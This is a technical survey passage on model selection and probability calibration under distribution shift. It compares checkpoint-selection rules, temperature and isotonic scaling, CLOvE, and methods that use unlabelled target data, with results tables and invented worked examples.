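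Oracle selection uses labels from the target environment, which the model is supposed to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. Because unlimited access would allow training on the target data, they allow only 20 queries per method and score only the final checkpoint of each run. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that methods with more hyperparameters benefit more, because they have more freedom to fit the test data. This concern applies to the Colored MNIST results of Yoshida and Naganuma. Even target accuracy does not identify the model with the best target probabilities. In the two-feature example, IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ matches the shape-only predictor's test accuracy but is badly miscalibrated.

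In the final version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods, and none beat ERM by more than one point of accuracy under equal conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses training-domain validation because it leaks no information from the target domain, but expresses doubt that this is the best way to select a model. A protocol that compares methods fairly can still be a poor way to choose a model to deploy.

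### Lowest source ECE above an accuracy threshold

Wald and colleagues proposed a rule that adds calibration in the sources as a second criterion:

1. Recalibrate every candidate on held-out source data, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from the model's outputs to the observed frequencies.
2. Measure each candidate's accuracy on held-out source data, and its ECE in each source separately.
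3. Discard the candidates whose accuracy is below a chosen threshold.
4. Of the rest, take the one with the lowest average ECE.

Wald and colleagues call the first step, recalibrating on the pooled data, crucial, though it is easy to overlook. In the two-feature example, a shape-only predictor with 85% confidence has an ECE of 10 points in each training environment, while a colour-only predictor with the same confidence has an ECE of 5 points. Without recalibration, the rule would select the colour-only predictor. Recalibration reduces the shape-only predictor's ECE to zero and leaves the colour-only predictor unchanged.

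The evidence dates from 2021 and comes from small networks on Colored MNIST. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models each with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, their own calibration penalty, varying the hyperparameters. Across the 300 models, average source ECE correlated at −0.92 with OOD accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty measured on the same held-out data. Choosing by source accuracy alone gave a model with 85.4% accuracy in training and 11.0% in the test environment. Using the ECE rule with a threshold below 75% gave a model with 65.0% accuracy in the test environment.

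They also tried the same rule with the IRMv1 penalty in place of ECE. On the usual Colored MNIST, the two were comparable except at high thresholds. Selecting with the penalty gave a worse model when shape agreed with the label 95% of the time, as in Kamath and colleagues' counterexample.

Test accuracy fell sharply once the threshold rose above 75%, which is the accuracy of the ideal invariant classifier. A developer working on a real task does not know that figure. Only models that use the shortcut remain if the threshold is too high, and a well-calibrated model that has learnt almost nothing can be selected if it is far too low. The −0.92 also comes from a dataset built so that its shortcut reverses, and it concerns OOD accuracy, not the quality of the OOD probabilities.

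### Choosing a checkpoint within one training run

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a related rule on a much larger scale and measured target probabilities directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks with five methods: ERM, IRM, VREx (the variance-of-risks penalty used alone), GroupDRO (which gives more weight to environments with larger errors) and CORAL (which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments). The benchmarks were PACS, TerraIncognita and OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday objects in four visual styles. Each benchmark has four environments, and each environment was used as the target in turn. With three hyperparameter settings and three random seeds, this made 540 runs. They saved 51 checkpoints per run, between step 0 and step 5,000.

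Their rule works as follows:

1. For each checkpoint, compute accuracy, NLL and class-wise ECE on the held-out data of each source, and average over the sources with equal weight.
2. Keep the checkpoints whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the best in the run.
3. Rescale NLL and class-wise ECE among those kept, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$\tilde m(\theta) = \frac{m(\theta) - m_{min}}{m_{max} - m_{min}}.$$

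4. Score each checkpoint by the larger of its two rescaled values and take the lowest score. Higher accuracy breaks a tie, then the earlier step.

The rule requires no recalibration or extra training. It compares only checkpoints from the same run, so it does not determine $\lambda$ or the training method.

The next table compares it with simpler rules. Each cell gives target accuracy, ECE and NLL, averaged over 180 runs. The ECE values are average squared gaps multiplied by 100, so they are not percentage points.

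| Selection rule (source data only) | OfficeHome | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest accuracy | 60.9%, 2.77, 4.27 | 80.7%, 1.63, 0.78 | 42.7%, 9.10, 2.34 |
| accuracy filter, then NLL and class-wise ECE | 61.1%, 2.48, 4.24 | 80.6%, 1.59, 0.77 | 43.0%, 8.90, 2.32 |
| lowest ECE alone | 2.55%, 0.04, 4.19 | 73.6%, 0.94, 0.79 | 41.4%, 6.86, 2.08 |
| lowest NLL alone | 60.4%, 1.92, 1.73 | 80.0%, 1.49, 0.69 | 42.8%, 8.90, 2.26 |

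Choosing a model by ECE alone fails badly on OfficeHome. In 94.4% of runs, it picked the checkpoint at step 0, before any training on the task. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the 65 classes, so its ECE is close to zero, but its NLL of 4.19 is no better than a uniform guess ($\ln 65 \approx 4.17$).

Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS, so the fair test is the 360 runs on the other two benchmarks. Compared with choosing the highest source accuracy, the average changes in the target were:

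| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points) | +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| ECE (squared gaps × 100) | −0.240 | −0.404 to −0.090 |
| Class-wise ECE (squared gaps × 100) | −0.182 | −0.284 to −0.080 |
| NLL | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The probabilities improved slightly on average. The square root of the ECE, which gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from about 16.6 to 15.7 percentage points on OfficeHome and from 30.2 to 29.8 on TerraIncognita. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they treat runs that share a seed as independent.

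The rule raised target accuracy on average but lowered it in 118 of the 540 runs. The loss was at least one point in 76 runs (14.1% of all runs) and at least 3 points in the worst 5%. The 0.5-point tolerance limits only the loss measured on the source data, and even the true source accuracy is uncertain. With 500 held-out images from each of three sources, about what PACS provides, a bound derived by Liu and colleagues guarantees with 95% probability only that a kept checkpoint's true source accuracy is within 10.6 points of the best.

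The two-part score is probably unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues kept the accuracy filter but ranked by NLL alone or by class-wise ECE alone, they found no clear difference in the target environment. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest NLL, without the filter, gave a lower target NLL than their own rule on all three benchmarks and an ECE that was no higher, but accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower. Most of the large NLL difference on OfficeHome probably comes from a few runs with extreme losses. In one IRM run, two versions of the filtered rule chose checkpoints whose NLLs differed by 73.

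### The results for IRM

The benefit depends on the training method. The table below shows the changes in accuracy, ECE and NLL, in that order, from selecting models by the filtered rule instead of by highest source accuracy. Each cell covers 36 runs.

| Method | OfficeHome | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | +0.35, −0.29, −0.044 | −0.69, +0.08, +0.019 | +0.53, −0.28, −0.025 |
| IRM | +0.09, −0.07, −0.007 | −0.30, +0.02, +0.006 | +0.28, +0.22, +0.023 |
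| VREx | +0.19, −0.23, −0.030 | +0.53, −0.14, −0.043 | +0.03, −0.47, −0.064 |

For IRM, ECE improves slightly on OfficeHome and gets worse on TerraIncognita, as does NLL. One reason for the small effect on OfficeHome is that an IRM run had only about two checkpoints within the tolerance on each of these benchmarks, compared with four or five for ERM. Differences this small, over 36 runs, may also be noise. VREx is the only one of the three whose probabilities improved on every benchmark. The study does not cover IB-IRM, BIRM or IRM Game. It tests PAIR's selection idea only on VREx models, where a version that filters by validation accuracy had a higher ECE than the study's own rule on all three benchmarks.

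How well a source ranking carries over to the target also varies by dataset. Among checkpoints within the tolerance, the rank correlation between source and target reliability was 0.51 on OfficeHome but 0.09 on PACS and 0.11 on TerraIncognita. For accuracy, it was between −0.05 and 0.14. Source accuracy is therefore almost useless for ranking checkpoints that are close, and a developer loses little by choosing among them by NLL.

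A tolerance of 0.5 points would be too narrow for data like Colored MNIST. The shape-only predictor is 10 points less accurate in training than ERM, so the filter would remove it before anyone looked at its calibration. None of the three benchmarks tests this situation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in DomainBed's other datasets the environment changes what the images look like, but probably not how they relate to labels. A developer who suspects a strong shortcut needs a much wider tolerance, as in the rule of Wald and colleagues.

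Averaging the weights of several checkpoints may work better than selecting one. In a separate set of 180 OfficeHome runs, averaging gave 62.6% accuracy and an NLL of 2.00, compared with 61.0% and 2.12 for the filtered rule. Averaging required recomputing the network's internal normalisation statistics on source data. Without that step, accuracy fell to 48.4%.

### Validating on an environment left out of training

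Liu and colleagues also tried leave-one-domain-out validation with ERM and VREx on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Setting aside one environment as the target left three sources. They trained on each pair of sources, tested on the third, and chose the checkpoint by the averaged results. The values below are ordinary ECE in the target, in percentage points.

| Selection rule | OfficeHome, ERM | OfficeHome, VREx | TerraIncognita, ERM | TerraIncognita, VREx | Average |
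|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| source accuracy | 11.7 | 13.7 | 32.3 | 26.2 | 21.0 |
| filtered rule on source data | 11.6 | 13.8 | 32.1 | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| left-out accuracy | 9.3 | 12.4 | 28.6 | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| filtered rule on left-out data | 8.6 | 12.1 | 28.6 | 21.1 | 17.6 |

Changing the validation data helped far more than changing the selection rule. On source data, the filtered rule gave almost no improvement in these runs. Compared with that rule, selecting by accuracy on left-out environments lowered ECE by 2.8 points (95% interval 1.8 to 3.7), with no clear difference in target accuracy. Selecting by calibration on the left-out environments lowered ECE by another 0.6 points (0.1 to 1.2). Source data may be less useful for validation because held-out images from familiar environments do not show how overconfident a network becomes on images from unfamiliar ones.

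The extra training runs are therefore probably worthwhile for a developer with three or more sources when the shift mainly changes how the inputs look. But whichever checkpoint is chosen, the ECE on TerraIncognita is above 20 points, which is far too high for anyone to rely on the probabilities.

### Do rankings of calibration methods survive a shift?

A developer may also want to use source ECE to choose between calibration methods. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a choice carries over to other datasets in medical vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. For eight pretrained models, they ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on one dataset and again on datasets from elsewhere. The datasets contained retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of tissue samples.

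Kendall's correlation between the methods' rankings on the source data and under shift averaged −0.06 over 30 comparisons. The correlation is 1 if every pair of methods keeps its order, −1 if every pair reverses and 0 if as many pairs reverse as not, so this average means that the better of two methods on the source data was also better under shift a little less than half the time. Seventeen of the correlations were negative and thirteen were positive, none significantly so. The average is more informative than any single comparison because, with only seven methods to rank, a single positive correlation is significant only if the agreement is strong.

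Some reversals were large. For one CLIP model on retinal images, ordinary prompt tuning had an average ECE of 4.4 points on familiar data, compared with 26.5 for a method that uses the pretrained model's original knowledge. Under shift, prompt tuning's ECE rose to 33.7, while the other method's fell to 15.8.

The study based each ranking on a single source dataset and included no IRM variant, so it does not contradict the rule of Wald and colleagues, which is to look for low calibration error in several environments at once. It does show that a low ECE in one environment is a weak reason to prefer a method in another.

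### A worked selection with invented numbers

All figures in this example are invented. A developer has trained a two-class model on patients from three hospitals and saved three checkpoints. The signed gap for each hospital is confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. For simplicity, the gap is the same at every confidence level, and class-wise ECE equals ECE.

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | NLL | Signed gaps | Average ECE |
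|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (step 300) | 78.0% | 0.48 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| B (step 2,000) | 85.6% | 0.36 | +2, +3, +4 | 3 |
| C (step 5,000) | 86.0% | 0.41 | +2, +6, +10 | 6 |

Selecting by accuracy alone gives C, and selecting by ECE alone gives A. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, the cut-off is 85.5%, which removes A. Of the remaining two, B has the lower NLL and the lower class-wise ECE, so both of its rescaled values are 0 and both of C's are 1. The rule therefore selects B, whose measured source accuracy is 0.4 points lower than C's.

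The rule of Wald and colleagues starts with recalibration. A crude way to recalibrate is to subtract each checkpoint's average gap, which leaves A with gaps of 0, 0 and 0; B with −1, 0 and +1; and C with −4, 0 and +4. The average ECEs are now 0, 0.7 and 2.7. The rule picks B if the accuracy threshold is 80% and A if it is 75%.

With 1,000 held-out patients per hospital, the difference between two hospitals' gaps has a standard error of about 1.6 points. C's gaps differ by 8 points, which is strong evidence that its outputs mean different things in different hospitals. B's differ by 2 points, which could easily be chance, and B is 7.6 points more accurate than A. The developer should therefore choose B unless there is separate evidence that it relies on a shortcut, such as its probabilities changing when someone covers the technicians' marks on the X-rays.

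## How to correct the probabilities during or after training

Even the best checkpoint can output wrong probabilities. In the invented example, checkpoint B is overconfident by 2 to 4 points in all three hospitals, and a single correction would remove most of that error. Corrections range from fitting one number after training to changing the training loss. A more complex correction does not always help, because some errors in the target domain cannot be detected without labels from it.

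### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits $z_k$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer picks the $T$ with the lowest NLL on held-out labelled cases, without changing the network. Dividing the logits by a positive $T$ keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Fitting a single parameter also requires little data. For a predictor that is right 75% of the time, 500 cases are enough to estimate the correct confidence with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

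In the two-feature example, when a penalty has shrunk the shape-only predictor's confidence from 75% to 55%, a temperature of 0.18 restores it to 75%. The predictor's accuracy is 75% in every environment, so a temperature fitted on training data also lowers its ECE in the test environment from 20 points to zero.

For a colour-only predictor with 60% confidence, the same procedure makes calibration worse in the test environment. Colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, so the fitted temperature is 0.23 and confidence rises to 85%. In the test environment, colour is right only 10% of the time, so the ECE rises from 50 to 75 points and the NLL from 0.88 to 1.72. Fitting the temperature on test labels would not fix this, because every positive temperature leaves the confidence above 50% and therefore the ECE above 40 points.

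Temperature scaling may also improve calibration only slightly in a network trained with IRMv1, because the penalty already targets the errors that rescaling the logits would correct. A temperature fitted on the sources then mainly corrects the difference between cases the network has memorised and held-out cases.

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested source-fitted scaling on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They selected a checkpoint from each run, fitted one temperature on the pooled held-out source data, and used the target data only for evaluation. The two datasets and five training methods gave ten combinations of 36 runs each.

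| Checkpoint selected by | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest source accuracy | 5.58 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| accuracy filter, then NLL and class-wise ECE | 5.48 | 4.99 | 2.19 | 1.97 |

Average ECE fell, but ECE improved in only five of the ten combinations under either selection rule. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the individual combinations, so it is unclear whether IRM is among the five. The ECE values appear to be squared gaps multiplied by 100, as in their main tables. If so, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from about 23.6 to 22.4 percentage points. Scaling also removed nearly all of their selection rule's small ECE advantage, so a developer who plans to scale anyway gains little from the rule.

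### Why the inputs used for fitting matter

A temperature can fail in the target even when the relationship between input and label stays the same. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, bound the damage. Let $C$ be the data used to fit the temperature, $L$ the loss, and $w(x) = p_{target}(x)/p_C(x)$ the density ratio. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_C[L] - \mathbb{E}_{target}[L]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_C(w)\;\mathbb{E}_C[L^2]}.$$

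If the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, $w$ is 1 everywhere and the bound is zero. If the target contains inputs that never occur in $C$, as under diversity shift in PACS, $w$ is infinite for those inputs and the bound guarantees nothing.

Suppose a model has 90% confidence on every image, but is right on 90% of sharp images and 60% of blurred ones. Blurred images make up 10% of the calibration data and half of the target data. The model is right 87% of the time on the calibration data, so the fitted temperature lowers its confidence to 87%. On the target data it is right 75% of the time, so its confidence is 12 points too high.

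Gong and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which need labelled data from several calibration domains but no target data. The simpler one fits a single temperature to all these domains together, hoping they cover more of the target's inputs. The other clusters the calibration images by their features from the network's second-to-last layer and fits a temperature for each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster, or one predicted by a regression fitted to the clusters' temperatures. If the clusters separate sharp from blurred images in the example, the confidences become 90% and 60%, which is correct for any mixture of the two in the target.

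On OfficeHome, Gong and colleagues' method lowered ECE by 8.86 percentage points compared with the best calibration methods designed for domain adaptation. This is better than one might expect, because those methods use unlabelled target data. However, Gong and colleagues used extra labelled domains, which also affected the comparison.

### A temperature for each environment

A single temperature fitted to pooled data can also be wrong in the environments that supplied the data. For example, a model might report 90% confidence but be right 80% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another, with equally many patients in each. The best temperature is 1.6 for the first hospital and 2.6 for the second. Fitting one temperature to the pooled data gives 2.0, which lowers the confidence to 75%. This is 5 percentage points too low in the first hospital and 5 too high in the second.

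Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found this pattern on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. Counting the clean images, it has 76 domains. A temperature fitted on all of them gave a good reliability diagram for the pooled data but much larger errors in individual domains. Their alternative has three steps:

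1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat T_k$ on held-out data from each domain $k$.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts $\hat T_k$ from an image's features in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. For each new image, predict a temperature from its features and divide its logits by that.

The third step does not require knowing the image's domain. The predicted class stays the same as long as the predicted temperature is positive. A linear regression can predict a zero or negative temperature, so an implementation needs a positive lower limit on the temperature.

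The next table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on domains not used for fitting. Each value is the ECE in percentage points, computed within each domain and then averaged across domains. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks from different users.

| Dataset | No correction | One temperature | Multi-domain temperatures |
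|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| RxRx1 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

Multi-domain scaling had the lowest error in all ten combinations of dataset and network that Yu and colleagues tried. The gain was sometimes tiny, as with one network on ImageNet-C (3.86 against 4.01). The single temperature slightly raised one network's error on that dataset, from 6.32 to 6.50.

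On RxRx1 and GLDv2, the network was not trained on the calibration domains either. That may be why even a single temperature worked better on RxRx1 than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, who fitted it on the training environments. Setting aside a whole environment for calibration is therefore worth considering, although a developer with three sources would have only two left for the invariance penalty. Three sources would also provide only three temperatures for fitting the regression, compared with dozens on ImageNet-C.

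Multi-domain scaling relies on features that show what kind of domain an image comes from. For the colour-only predictor with 85% confidence, the best temperatures in the two training environments are 0.79 and 1.25. But both colours are equally common in each environment, so the regression cannot use colour to tell the environments apart. It predicts the average temperature, 1.02, for every case and corrects almost nothing. The method therefore suits shifts in how the inputs look, but the fitted temperatures are also a useful warning of shifts in how the inputs relate to the labels. By Lemma 1, one transformation corrects an invariant model's probabilities in every environment, so if the best temperatures clearly differ between training environments, the model is probably not invariant.

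### Isotonic regression, pooled and robust

Isotonic regression replaces the single temperature with a non-decreasing function of the model's output. It picks the function with the lowest squared error on held-out labels, so it can correct a model that is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%. It needs more data than fitting a temperature does. If the 20 held-out cases with the highest outputs all have label 1, it assigns them a probability of 100%. This happens 12% of the time when the true frequency of label 1 among such cases is 90%, and any later case in that range with label 0 then has an infinite NLL.

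Unlike a temperature, the function can change accuracy. If 60% of the cases with an output of 40% have label 1, the function raises their output to 60%, and the predicted class changes from 0 to 1.

Wald and colleagues compared two ways of fitting it for several environments. The "naive" version pools the held-out data. The robust version looks for the function $h$ that minimises the squared error in the worst environment:

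$$\min_{h\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_{e \in E_{train}}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\big(h(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\big)^2,$$

where $f_{e,i}$ is the model's output for case $i$ in environment $e$ and $N_e$ is the number of cases there. This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.

The robust version aims to limit the worst miscalibration, but squared error also depends on how hard each environment is to predict. For the colour-only predictor, the pooled version leaves confidence at 85%, with a gap of 5 points in each training environment. Colour is less reliable in the second environment, so the squared error is always larger there, and the robust version lowers confidence to 80% to minimise it. The predictor is then perfectly calibrated in the second environment, but the gap in the first doubles to 10 points. In the test environment, the gap shrinks only from 75 points to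 70.

### CLOvE: penalising calibration error during training

Post-processing changes the outputs but not the features behind them. Wald and colleagues therefore also proposed a training penalty, CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments). It builds on an existing kernel measure of calibration error. For a batch of $m$ cases from environment $e$, let $\hat p_i$ be the confidence in case $i$ and $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The measure is

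$$r_e = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - \hat p_i)(c_j - \hat p_j)\,k(\hat p_i, \hat p_j), \qquad k(p,p') = e^{-2.5\,(p-p')^2}.$$

CLOvE sums $r_e$ over the training environments, and the training loss becomes

$$\sum_{e \in E_{train}} \big(R^e + \lambda\, r_e\big).$$

Each term multiplies the errors of two cases. If the model is overconfident on both, or underconfident on both, the product tends to be positive, which increases the penalty. The kernel $k$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. With unlimited data, the measure is zero only if the model is calibrated at every confidence level.

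Unlike the IRMv1 penalty, this measure detects the opposite errors at 60% and 90% confidence in the earlier example. In that example $r_e$ is 0.0022, slightly below the 0.0025 for a uniform gap of 5 points. But because this kernel is wide, opposite errors still partly cancel, which weakens the penalty. Equal and opposite gaps of 10 points at 60% and 90% confidence give 0.001, a tenth of the value for a uniform gap of 10 points.

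On the two-feature problem, only the shape-only classifier and the constant are calibrated in both training environments, so only they have zero CLOvE penalty, and of the two, shape-only has the lower ordinary loss. The penalty also works on the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues. The predictor that IRMv1 selects there has a CLOvE penalty of about 0.0005 over the two environments, almost all of it from the second, so shape-only has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 200. As with IRMv1, some dependence on colour remains at any finite $\lambda$.

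Small batches make it harder to tell calibrated and miscalibrated models apart by their penalties, because the sum includes each case paired with itself, which adds a positive amount even for a calibrated model. With 64 cases from an environment, the calibrated shape-only predictor has an average penalty of 0.0029 in the usual two-feature example, more than the 0.0025 that the colour-only predictor would have with unlimited data. Wald and colleagues used 512 cases per environment on Colored MNIST.

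When colour was the stable feature in Colored MNIST, most CLOvE models came close to the log-loss of the ideal invariant classifier. The stable feature was hard to learn when it was the digit. The digit disagreed with the label 5% of the time, and the network misread digits about as often.

### The WILDS results of 2021

Wald and colleagues also tested these methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, three of which are in the table. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of land use, and its score is accuracy in the worst region. Camelyon17 has tissue images from five hospitals, one of which is the target. CivilComments has online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its environments are the demographic groups the comments mention. Values are accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over four runs.

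| Training method and dataset | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, FMoW | 32.6 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 3.5 | 44.2 ± 1.8 |
| IRM, FMoW | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 1.4 |
| ERM, Camelyon17 | 66.7 ± 14.4 | 71.2 ± 8.9 | 71.2 ± 8.6 | 75.8 ± 4.9 |
| IRM, Camelyon17 | 70.9 ± 6.8 | 73.3 ± 6.6 | 73.4 ± 6.9 | 74.0 ± 6.1 |
| ERM, CivilComments | 63.7 ± 2.6 | 77.0 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.8 | 80.4 ± 0.7 |
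| IRM, CivilComments | 40.6 ± 16 | 69.0 ± 1.3 | 68.9 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 2.0 |

For IRM, CLOvE's gain of 10.9 points on FMoW is far larger than the spread between runs, but its gain of 3.1 points on Camelyon17 is not. On CivilComments, CLOvE did slightly worse than pooled isotonic regression, which takes much less work. ERM followed by CLOvE had higher average accuracy than IRM followed by CLOvE on all three datasets, so starting from an IRM model brought no visible benefit.

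In these experiments, CLOvE also had the advantage of training a new network with three hidden layers on the original model's features, using labelled validation data. The comparison does not include the same network trained on the same data without the calibration penalty, so part of the gain may come from the additional training. More importantly, these results are all accuracies, so they do not show how well the corrected probabilities matched the frequencies in the target.

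### Using unlabelled data from the target

Hospitals often have many X-rays from the new site before anyone has labelled them. The usual way to use such data is importance weighting. A separate classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs, its outputs are used to estimate the density ratio, and the developer fits the temperature on source cases weighted by that ratio. In the example with blurred images, each sharp image gets a weight of 0.56 and each blurred one a weight of 5. The weighted accuracy is then 75%, as in the target, and so is the confidence after scaling. Weighting also makes the fitted temperature noisier, because 1,000 cases with these weights carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. With larger ratios, the fitted temperature becomes unstable.

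Dong and colleagues avoid the density ratio. Their Expectation Consistency Loss, published in 2026, measures how far a model is from their condition for calibration to carry over under covariate shift, namely that each output has the same average true probability in source and target. An additional output layer on the same network learns the label probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$ from labelled source data. The procedure then sorts source and target cases into bins by the main model's output and compares the averages of these estimates:

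$$\hat L = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{n_j^t}{n^t}\,\big\| \hat E_{s,j} - \hat E_{t,j} \big\|.$$

Here $\hat E_{s,j}$ and $\hat E_{t,j}$ are the average estimated probabilities of the source and target cases in bin $j$, and $n_j^t/n^t$ is the share of target cases in that bin. If the source cases in a bin average 80% and the target cases 60%, training changes the network so that the two groups no longer share an output. Dong and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy and use soft bins to make it differentiable. They also keep running averages for each bin, because small batches would give biased gradients.

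They tested the method on three collections of digit images, using each in turn as the target and the other two as sources. The table gives ECE on the target, in percentage points, for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Each value is an average over ten runs.

| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 27.3 | 22.9 | 61.9 |
| source-fitted temperature | 27.7 | 22.7 | 61.3 |
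| TransCal (importance weighting) | 26.9 | 21.8 | 63.7 |
| DRL (distributionally robust learning) | 22.3 | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| PseudoCal (artificial target data) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 52.4 |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | 8.5 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| training with target labels | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The temperature fitted on source data changed almost nothing. In eight of nine combinations of three networks and three targets, the Expectation Consistency Loss had the lowest ECE of the methods without target labels, and accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +2.1 points. But on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, its ECE was still 21 to 39 points, too high for anyone to act on the probabilities. The method also needs the target inputs during training, so every new target requires retraining.

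All these methods assume that the probability of a label given the input is the same in source and target. That is plausible for digits, but it fails in the two-feature example. The ERM predictor gives each combination of shape and colour its own output, so the source and target cases in a bin are identical and have the same estimated probabilities. The Expectation Consistency Loss is therefore zero, although the ECE in the test environment is 64 points. Correcting this error requires information about how labels relate to inputs in the target, which unlabelled images cannot provide.

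### Using the target's base rate or labels

A change in base rate is easier to correct if the inputs within each class still look the same. The correction subtracts the difference between the two base rates, in log-odds, from every logit, and it requires only an estimate of the target's base rate. In the earlier example, where the share of label 1 falls from 50% to 10%, the difference is 2.2, and subtracting it turns the shape-only predictor's outputs of 75% and 25% into the correct 25% and 3.6%. Temperature scaling cannot do this because dividing a positive logit by a temperature never makes it negative. For a pneumonia model moved from Mount Sinai to NIH, where the base rate falls from 34.2% to 1.2%, the correction would turn an output of 50% into 2.3%. That would still be wrong if the model used the hospital as a shortcut, since the images within each class would then differ between the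 hospitals in ways that affect the output.

With labelled target cases and two classes, Platt scaling is a natural choice. It fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$, giving the new probability $\sigma(az+b)$. The intercept corrects for a change in base rate, and the slope replaces the temperature. If the slope is allowed to be negative, Platt scaling can repair the colour-only predictor. With a slope of −1.27, the predictor chooses the opposite class in the test environment with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The repair is specific to that environment and would fail wherever colour relates to the label as it did in training.

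Fitting two parameters takes few labels when both classes are common, but many more when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1.2%, a random sample of 200 patients contains only two or three with the disease.

The table matches the corrections to the available data, from the least to the most informative about the target.

| Available data | Suitable correction | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
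| a few hundred held-out source cases | one temperature | differences between environments and any new error in the target |
| thousands of held-out source cases, two classes | isotonic regression, with a check of each environment | the same, but it can correct different errors at different confidence levels |
| labelled cases from many environments, preferably not used in training | temperatures by cluster or predicted from features | changes in the relation between input and label |
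| several distinct sources, large batches and the option to retrain | CLOvE | reliance on spurious features that the sources do not expose |
| unlabelled target inputs | importance-weighted temperature or, with retraining, Expectation Consistency Loss | changes in the relation between input and label |
| the target's base rate | a shift of the logits | changes in how the inputs look within a class |
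| labelled target cases with enough of each class | Platt scaling for two classes, one temperature for more | information that the model's outputs no longer contain |
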